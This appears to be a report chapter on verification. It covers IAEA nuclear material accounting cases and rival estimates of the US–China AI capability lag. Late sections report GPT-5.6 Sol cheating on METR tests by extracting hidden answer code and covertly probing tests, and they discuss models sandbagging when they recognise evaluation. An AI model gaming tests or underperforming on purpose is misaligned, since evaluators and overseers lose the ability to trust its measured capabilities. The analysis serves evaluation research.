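The IAEA expects the material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant to have a standard deviation of 1 percent, a figure it set in the 1970s from operating experience. It expects 0.2 percent at uranium enrichment plants and 25 percent at separate waste stores. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, about the size of Japan's Rokkasho plant, 1 percent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

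As with test yields, accepting a 5 percent false alarm rate puts the action level 1.645 standard deviations above zero, here at 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. The smallest loss that the balance can detect with 95 percent probability is twice as large, about 263 kg, or some 33 significant quantities.

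The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates.

| False alarms accepted | Action level | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 186 kg | 1.3% | 318 kg |
| 5% | 132 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 20% | 67 kg | 23% | 199 kg |

In every row, the balance is almost as likely to set off an alarm when nothing is missing as when 8 kg is missing, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of a loss that size. To detect an 8 kg loss reliably at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the plant would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of its throughput.

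An error of 80 kg in 8 tonnes of plutonium implies that many measurements are wrong in the same direction, perhaps because of a badly calibrated tank or a steady loss to waste that nobody measures well. Independent random errors would mostly cancel out. If the plant measured its plutonium in 400 batches of 20 kg, each with an independent error of 1 percent, the total would be uncertain by only about 4 kg.

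In the conference paper *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With the same formula and a slightly smaller throughput, Miller estimated that Rokkasho's smallest reliably detectable loss would be 246 kg. Lyman takes this to mean that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kg before anyone could be 95 percent certain it had happened. That is a little too pessimistic, because a measured shortfall of about 123 kg would already be above the action level, and a diversion of that size would have an even chance of setting off the alarm.

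Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at large plutonium plants, and Lyman found that this was still true fifteen years later. According to Lyman, the IAEA once acknowledged that it could not detect the loss of a single significant quantity at such plants. It adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could do, then dropped that goal from its criteria in 1991. Some people saw the change as an attempt to raise standards, but Lyman suspects it also hid how poor the accounting method was.

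Other critics reached similar conclusions over several decades. *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing And The Problems Of Safeguarding*, a report on federal reprocessing plants by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), warned that enough material for a weapon could go missing undetected for a long time. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) warned that enough material for many bombs could go missing undetected at civil fuel plants.

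An error margin of 200 kg in plutonium accounting does not mean that 200 kg is missing, or that a thief could take that much every year without much risk. Some critics confuse the margin with missing plutonium. Wisconsin Project's *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan* quotes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's concern that 200 to 300 kg a year could remain unaccounted for in Japan, and argues that over the life of the agreement this would be enough for hundreds of bombs.

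Lyman also argues that the IAEA should accept more false alarms to improve the chance of detection, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. The table suggests that this would help little at a plant like Rokkasho. Even with one false alarm in every five balances, a theft of 8 kg would go undetected more than three quarters of the time. False alarms can also be much more expensive at a nuclear plant than at an airport.

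Explaining a discrepancy can be expensive. Soon after a fuel plant opened at Tokai-mura, Japan, in 1988, its operator noticed plutonium powder building up inside the equipment. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder without dismantling anything, but only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that somebody had taken 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the powder directly. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent about $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for. The powder had evidently been in the equipment, though the amount still missing could have been more than one significant quantity.

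### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

IAEA inspectors verify a plant's stock between the yearly stocktakings, in addition to checking the yearly balance, because a theft discovered at the end of the year might be discovered too late. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon components in one to three weeks. According to Lyman, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within one month.

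More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect. If the 8-tonne plant balanced its accounts every month and each balance was also accurate to 1 percent, the standard deviation would be 6.7 kg. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the smallest reliably detectable loss in a month would fall to 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. But twelve such tests a year would produce at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5 percent, the IAEA would have to raise the action level, which would increase the smallest detectable loss to about 29 kg.

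A slow theft would still be hard to detect. A thief who took 8 kg over a year would need only 0.67 kg a month, a tenth of the monthly standard deviation. Adding up the twelve monthly balances would help if their errors were independent, because the standard deviation of the yearly total would be only about 23 kg. It would not help if the same badly calibrated tank caused the error every month.

The IAEA also uses seals and cameras. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they can check the seal on their next visit instead of measuring the contents again. A thief would have to break or forge the seal to take even a small amount. Cameras can record someone opening a store or moving a container when the plant has reported no transfer. These measures work best for plutonium in storage. They are less useful for plutonium flowing through pipes, because a seal can't enclose it and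 the plant moves it constantly in normal operation.

The critics' 246 kg therefore describes what the yearly balance can detect by itself, not the most that a thief could take from Rokkasho unnoticed. It is harder to say how much the other measures add, and the IAEA describes their deterrent effect as essentially impossible to quantify.

The British reprocessing plant Thorp gives some reason for caution about claims of constant monitoring. In 2001 its operator and European inspectors described its near-real-time accounting system as fully operational. Four years later, a broken pipe leaked 190 kg of dissolved plutonium inside the plant, and nobody noticed for about eight months. Safeguards staff, rather than the safety systems, found the first sign of the leak when they compared the amount of plutonium that should have arrived with the amount they measured.

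### Two measurements of one batch

When one plant ships nuclear material to another, both record the amount. The IAEA calls the sender's figure minus the recipient's the *shipper–receiver difference*. If the sender lists 100 kg in a drum and the recipient measures 95 kg, the difference is 5 kg. Neither plant has to accept that its figure is wrong. The plants report the difference, and inspectors compare it with the combined error they would expect from the two measurements.

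Suppose each plant's measurement has a standard deviation of 1 percent and the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 1² + 0.95², or about 1.4 kg. A difference of 5 kg is more than three times that and needs investigating. If each plant's measurement had a standard deviation of 2 percent, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 2.8 kg, and even a two-standard-deviation test would not flag the same 5 kg.

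The negotiators at the Vienna troop talks never agreed on how much two honest counts of Eastern soldiers could differ. Under a shipper–receiver test, by contrast, the parties know in advance how large a difference will lead to questions. Each party must also state how accurate its own figures are, and a party that claims high accuracy will find it harder to explain away a difference later.

Small differences can each pass the test and still add up, so the IAEA also defines a cumulative total. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have received. That is about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. Random errors would largely have cancelled out over that period, so a shortfall that large suggests a bias in the estimates, a loss that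 the plant did not measure, or theft.

A few months later the Japanese government attributed 106 kg of the difference to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay, since one isotope of plutonium turns into americium while the fuel waits for reprocessing. This left 59 kg unexplained, still about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. The explanation was worked out after the fact from quantities nobody measured well at the time, so it is weaker than one the plant could have given as the shortfall grew. Lyman's objection does not show that anybody took the plutonium.

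A shipper–receiver test also cannot detect collusion between the two plants. A government that controls both can have them report matching false figures, so the IAEA's inspectors make some measurements of their own.

### North Korea's 100 grams

The IAEA distinguishes between a *correct* declaration and a *complete* one. A declaration is correct if the material on the list is there in the stated amount. It is complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what they are shown. To test completeness, they have to find out how much material the state could have produced and what happened to all of it.

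North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the government sent its initial report on 4 May. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994), the country declared about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for even a crude bomb. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged fuel rods taken out of a small reactor at Yongbyon, and maintained that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990.

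The inspectors could weigh the plutonium and analyse the isotopes in both the plutonium and the reprocessing waste. Chemical separation doesn't change the proportions of plutonium isotopes, so plutonium left in the waste should match the product from the same fuel. The isotopes can also show when the separation took place. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium already present. About 5 percent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year after separation, and about 13 percent within three years. Samples that give different dates are hard to explain by a single separation.

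The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes a mismatch between the plutonium and waste North Korea declared and the IAEA's own analysis. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had more of it than it had declared.

The International Atomic Energy Agency could not tell whether the difference between the plutonium North Korea had declared and the amount it had separated was in grams or kilograms. Isotope ratios can show that a separation took place and roughly when, but not how much was separated, because a gram and a kilogram from the same batch have the same ratios. To estimate the amount, inspectors would have needed to know much more about the waste and about how long the reactor had run on each load of fuel. In early 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors examine two sites suspected of holding more waste.

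*North Korean Plutonium Production* used inspection results and intelligence to estimate that North Korea might already have separated 6 to 13 kg of plutonium. That is 60 to 130 times the declared amount, and the range extends from below one significant quantity to well above it. The evidence was therefore strong enough for the IAEA to reject North Korea's declared baseline, but not to establish a reliable replacement.

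### South Africa's records

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. Ten days earlier, the government had finished moving the uranium from its secret nuclear weapons back to its civil atomic energy corporation. The government declared this uranium in its initial report that October without disclosing the weapons programme. The IAEA's member states had asked the agency to verify that the inventory in the report was complete.

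Most of the highly enriched uranium came from a pilot plant at Pelindaba that had begun operating in the 1970s. An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a much larger amount of depleted uranium, or *tails*, with less. It neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so inspectors tried to compare the total uranium-235 in the product and tails with the amount that had gone in.

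IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy in the material balance of a South African enrichment plant. The plant had measured its enriched product to the standards of the time, but it had no formal programme for checking its measurements of the tails, the depleted uranium left after enrichment, because its managers gave this material little financial value. In *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, an interview published by the US national laboratory PNNL, one participant explains that the balance was no use because almost all the material was in the tails.

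For example, a plant that enriches natural uranium to 90 percent and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its tails will produce about 223 kg of tails for each kilogram of product. If the plant makes 600 kg of product, an error of only 0.02 percentage points in measuring the uranium-235 content of the tails would shift the material balance by 27 kg of uranium-235, which is more than a significant quantity.

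The inspectors therefore also used the plant's operating history to estimate how much it could have produced. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but South Africa still had many from the mid-1970s. The inspectors examined which parts of the plant had been working, what had gone in and come out, and how much electricity the plant had used since 1980. South Africa said, for example, that technical problems had stopped production of enriched uranium from August 1979 to July 1981. Secretly running the plant for much of that time would have required power, so the electricity records could help test the claim.

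Because there were so many records, the team checked random samples and studied in detail the periods when production had changed. It found the records consistent with one another and with the declared production. South Africa also gave the IAEA its own yearly figures for material unaccounted for, but the team considered them too uncertain to use.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had "found no evidence" that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. This is weaker than saying the inventory was complete, and a visit its team had made that year shows why the difference matters. Acting on information it had received, the team asked to see Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert. Officials said that a building there was an air force store and workshop. The team took samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. In March 1993 the South African president announced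 that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for nuclear tests.

The announcement did not undermine the IAEA's finding about the uranium, because the government had included the weapons material on its list. But it gave the inspectors more to explain and more people to ask. They made four more visits, went through many thousands of operating records, and obtained copies of several thousand, along with specimens of originals. They also studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) also reports that the plant produced less than its designers expected. Without evidence of the chemical losses, inspectors could not have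 told whether the plant had worked badly or its owners had hidden part of its output.

By September 1993 the IAEA had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. It said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could not have made more than was consistent with the declaration. The agency had given lower priority to a larger plant that made low-enriched uranium, and had not resolved a similar discrepancy there. South Africa also had no records of how much natural and depleted uranium it had transferred to the weapons programme. South Africa said it had regarded this uranium as ordinary metal.

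The conclusion was a judgement that outsiders could not fully check, because the IAEA's reports do not give the size of the discrepancies. Records can also be falsified, but to hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to alter many years of production logs, electricity figures and transfer records so that they still agreed. In a PNNL companion interview, a participant says the inspectors could assess completeness only because the records had survived.

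When the IAEA assessed the declarations of South Africa and North Korea, the size of the gap in a state's accounts mattered less than whether the state had an explanation that inspectors could test. The IAEA could not fully close the numerical gaps in South Africa's accounts, but it accepted the declaration of highly enriched uranium because the state's explanation, poor measurement of the enrichment tails, fitted the other evidence. It rejected North Korea's declaration of about 100 grams of plutonium, even though the proven error might have been only grams, because the claim of a single separation did not fit the other evidence.

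These cases, and the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in other countries, led the IAEA to seek wider powers. In 1997 its members approved a model for an additional agreement under which states give more information about their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places. If a state has accepted the agreement and the IAEA has found no sign of anything undeclared, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material, not just the material on the list, remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion for a state in 1999. Lyman reports that the IAEA's director of safeguards conceded that even these powers could not ensure it would find every undeclared activity at an undeclared site.

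## Rival estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models

South Africa and North Korea each gave inspectors a nuclear declaration to check. The United States and China have made no such declarations about their AI models, so comparisons have to rely on outside tests and company claims. A common measure is the *capability lag*, the time it takes one country's models to match a level of performance that another country's models have reached. The lag would determine when an agreement began to bind each side. If US models reached a reporting threshold in January, Chinese models would reach it in May if the lag were four months, or in September if it were eight.

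The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a testing body in the Commerce Department, put it about 8 months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a lag of about 3 to 6 months. The research institute Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For cyber tasks alone, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives an estimate of 4 to 7 months.

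Epoch AI and the British institute compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons gave similar results because the leading open models were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American. The results would differ if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

Chinese institutions have published less that can be compared with these figures. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes work by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, which monitors models from 15 developers around the world for risks of cyber attacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control. These risks depend on a model's safeguards as well as its ability. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai repeats the finding of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that the gap has narrowed significantly and that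 the two countries' models have repeatedly traded the lead. There is no known Chinese government estimate of the gap in months, so DeepSeek's own claim is the nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI's figure.

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the Stanford gap as 2.7 percent. This may be compatible with a lead of eight months, though it sounds much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a difference of 5 percent. Epoch AI notes that a gap of 8 points is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

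### How CAISI turns test results into months

CAISI starts with a table showing which of 35 models solved which tasks from 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It then applies a method from psychology and school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an unknown ability and each task an unknown difficulty, linked by the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here *p* is the probability that the model solves the task, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even, so the model succeeds half the time. When ability is one unit higher, the odds rise to 2.7 to 1, so the model succeeds 73 percent of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics)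 and to each benchmark within a domain.

CAISI then rescales the ability scores so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. Its later reports describe the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, which is nearly the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

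The same 460-point gap can look large or small in raw scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. If V4 solves a task 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61 percent of the time, but if V4 already solves it 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve on that by less than five percentage points. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, while on a set of hard hacking challenges they scored 32 and 71 percent. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that tasks nearly every model passes or fails do little to distinguish models.

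CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting each model's ability against its release date and drawing a straight line through each country's frontier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) defines a frontier model as one with more ability than any earlier model from the same country. The lines start with the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to support reasoning. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, which is how long ago the US line passed the level the Chinese line has now reached.

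CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. If the US frontier rose 460 points from GPT-5's level to GPT-5.5's in eight and a half months, it gained about 54 points a month. V4's score has a 95 percent error margin of 28 points, equal to about two weeks of progress at that rate. For the lag to be five months instead of eight, V4 would have to score about 160 points higher, nearly six times the margin. Random error in V4's score therefore explains very little of the disagreement with DeepSeek. CAISI gives no error margin for its eight-month estimate, which also depends on how well a straight line describes each country's progress.

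The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between, which depends on how many tests of each kind the evaluators include.

### Choosing the tests

CAISI found that V4 did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported than on CAISI's own. It interpreted DeepSeek's data as placing V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. But DeepSeek itself claimed a lag of 3 to 6 months, and on its internal tests of computer tasks V4 only approached Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI estimated a lag of 8 months, so the two organisations disagree by 2 to 5 months, not the 6 months that CAISI's comparison implies. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to claim parity, so its admission of a lag is more credible than its upper limit of six months.

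V4 trailed US models most on tests its developer had not featured. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a partly private set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46 and 79. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software repair, the scores were closer, at 74 and 81.

Developers can train models for public tests, either deliberately or inadvertently because the questions have spread across the internet. *How far behind are open models?* compares separate sets of public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, so its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low.

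Results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 show how much a developer's choice of tests can change the estimated gap. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July 2026. By that count, there was no lag. Within a week, the American and British institutes reported that K3 was far behind US models at hacking.

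### One match, two dates

Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight also differ because the two organisations measure the lag from different dates. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored just above GPT-5 (released 7 August 2025) on Epoch AI's index, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (released 18 November 2025). When CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5, it counted from the release of the matched model. By that method, K2.6 was more than eight months behind. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the best closed model was no better than the open one. Considering only these three models, that day was 17 November, and the lag was five months.

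Both numbers are correct because the United States first had a model at about that level eight months earlier and one clearly above it five months earlier.

Epoch AI also uses a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. It randomly resamples its benchmark data many times, recalculates every score, and counts the open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of these trials. If it instead required the open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. Under the 5 percent rule, poor data make the lag look shorter because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better.

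Epoch AI also lengthens its estimate by averaging the lag over every day in the period. An open model's lag grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it. CAISI and the British institute compare a model with its rivals as of its release, when its lag is shortest.

### Six lags for two models

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.4, from 3.4 months earlier, using an index compiled by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

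UK AISI tested both Chinese models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on an attack against a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The table shows each model's lag at release, calculated from the release dates of the US models it matched.

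| Estimate | What it covers | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests it chose | 3–6 months | 2 months or less, coding only |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | – | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | – | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | 8 months | 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |

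The British institute's headline estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap fits GLM-5.2 better than V4. In the simulated network, V4 performed worse than a US model that was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations than short tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it failed to persist with a long plan. But the simulations more closely resemble the threat that an agreement about cyber attacks would address.

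CAISI's overall estimate of the gap fell from 8 months for V4 to 6 months for GLM-5.2, but some of the apparent progress may come from a change in the tests. The May evaluation included abstract reasoning, where V4 did poorly, as one of five domains, while the July report lists no abstract reasoning test. On PortBench, which was in both evaluations, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and V4 scored 44 percent.

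The organisations also disagree on whether the gap is closing. The British institute found that the cyber lag was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and had since shrunk. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four, although the earlier figure was an average over nearly three years. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, suggests that the gap may be widening. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months for cyber, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

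The estimates measure how long ago US models passed the level that Chinese models have now reached, so a short lag also does not mean that China will soon reach today's US level. The British institute observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability with two US models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its estimate of 4 to 7 months could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

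### Prompts, budgets and hosting

Elicitation also affects scores. CAISI's mathematics tests used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Near the top of a test, that is a large change on CAISI's scale. A fall from 98.6 percent, GLM-5.2's score on one of the tests, to 93.6 would cut the odds of success almost fivefold, equivalent to about 270 points if all the questions were equally hard. The overall score would fall by much less because it also covers other subjects, but the example shows how a few lines of instructions could have a larger effect than the stated error margin.

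Testers can also underestimate an open model by running it badly. *How far behind are open models?* points out that people with private tests often use outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting may inflate the measured gap. CAISI ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers with the developers' recommended settings. To check its setup, it reproduced the developers' published scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This check would reveal a serious fault, but multiple-choice questions are a weaker test of whether the setup suits tasks that take hours.

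For those longer tasks, CAISI gave every model the same basic software tools and the same allowance of text to process. UK AISI did not tune its setup to open models either, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Models could also be compared fairly at equal cost. A run through the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4, so the same money would have bought about 70 attempts with V4 for each one with Opus 4.5. An attacker who needs to succeed only once might care more about the equal-cost comparison, and two governments could in good faith choose different comparisons.

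### Why Kimi K3 has a wider interval

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 but had not yet published its parameters when the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, examined it together. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only some of their cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks each involve a flaw in V8, the software that runs web-page programs in the Chrome browser. Other models' scores are based on more tasks of more kinds.

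K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. If the tasks were independent and graded pass or fail, the 95 percent error margin would be about 14 percentage points either way, or roughly 115 points on CAISI's scale. Adding the 285 tasks in CAISI's hacking challenges would shrink the margin to about 5 percentage points, or 40 points on the scale. ExploitBench gives partial credit, so K3's actual margin differs from this estimate, but having few tasks still widens it.

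A wider interval doesn't correct for bias in a single benchmark. If K3 is worse at attacking browsers than at other kinds of hacking, its score understates its overall hacking ability. The evaluators could partly check for this using the simulated network, where K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs.

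The wide interval also does not change the main finding. Leading US models achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 and GLM-5.2 did so on none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The size of K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, but CAISI had reported 21.4 percent two weeks earlier, with a margin of 0.9. The joint assessment does not explain the change.

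### When a model cheats in the test

METR (2026), an independent US testing organisation, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one software task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In other cases, it covertly added programs designed to reveal the tests its work would have to pass.

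METR calculated the horizon under three scoring conventions:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Under the usual rule, the top of the interval is about 3.5 times the central estimate. Counting the cheating as success multiplies that estimate by at least 24. If horizons doubled every four months, say, a 24-fold increase would take about 18 months, more than twice CAISI's estimate of the entire US–China lag. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on other test results and long-term trends.

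Repeating the test would not settle how to score cheating. A company that wants a model to follow its instructions when writing software has good reason to count cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking may not want to, because a model that breaks into the test system to find the answers has shown some of the skill the government fears. METR also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two institutes could apply the same scoring rule and still get different results.

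### Objections to CAISI's figure

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has a stake in the result. It helps decide who may use American AI, and in June 2026 it placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). CAISI also looks at Chinese models partly as a threat and a competitor. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement of an earlier evaluation by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, cited the rapid spread of Chinese models and possible risks to US national security. An estimate showing a large American lead would help US companies sell their products, but a small lead would help officials who want more money for AI or tighter controls on chips. It is therefore unclear which way the department's interest would push the estimate.

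Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 did badly, because CAISI has not published its tasks. A Chinese agency with its own private tests might reach the opposite conclusion, and Americans would be equally unable to check it. But if CAISI published the PortBench tasks, developers could train on them, and the test would lose much of its value.

CAISI says it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not choose them based on the results. This rules out dropping a test because V4 did well on it, but it is a weaker safeguard against choosing tests on which Chinese models were already likely to struggle, since CAISI had evaluated earlier DeepSeek models. CAISI also chose to weight the five domains equally. It has complained that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, and a single overall ability score is open to the same criticism.

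Other sources give CAISI's figure some support. The private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* also show a wider gap than the public ones. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the model felt further behind than DeepSeek's estimate of 3 to 6 months, though this was only an impression. The British result of 5 months on short cyber tasks suggests a shorter lag than CAISI's figure, but it covers only one of CAISI's five domains. Taken together, the evidence supports a lag of more than 3 months for V4 better than it supports 8 months in particular.

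Not all American politicians use the American estimate. In August 2026 Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were potentially only 3 to 6 months behind, the same range DeepSeek had given for V4. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its findings about how Chinese models spread propaganda. If an agency can choose which results to publish, a foreign government has reason to wonder what the unpublished ones show.

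### Unreleased models and deliberate underperformance

Most of these estimates date a model from its release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. If a US company finished its model four months before release and a Chinese company finished its own one month before release, a lag of eight months between the releases would mean a lag of 11 months in what the companies could do. If the delays were reversed, the true lag would be five months. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition.

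Governments can increase this error unintentionally. After the Commerce Department imposed its controls in June, Anthropic shut off access to both models for everyone, and Axios suggested that other American companies might become wary of showing their best work. Chinese companies can hold back too. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's parameters while it finished safety work.

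The two governments do not have equal access even to known models. CAISI tested leading US models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. A Chinese institute using the public versions would meet those refusals and probably underestimate the models. It could measure V4 as well as CAISI did, but not GPT-5.5. Independent testers in the United States also need a company's cooperation. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information.

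Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than a missing model. A developer could train a model to fail certain tasks, or give testers a weaker version than the one it uses itself. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognised that it was in a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, although that model cheated to raise its score, not to lower it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that another testing group, Apollo Research, found the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may have noticed less often, or noticed without mentioning it.

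Reproducing a developer's published scores, as CAISI did, would not reveal whether the developer had understated them. DeepSeek and Z.ai currently have little reason to understate their scores, because high scores attract customers, but a reporting threshold would give them a reason. Testers who have a model's parameters can train it further on the tasks and see whether its score jumps suspiciously. If they can access it only through the company's servers, they may not even know whether they are testing the same model the company uses internally.

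## Reporting thresholds for training compute

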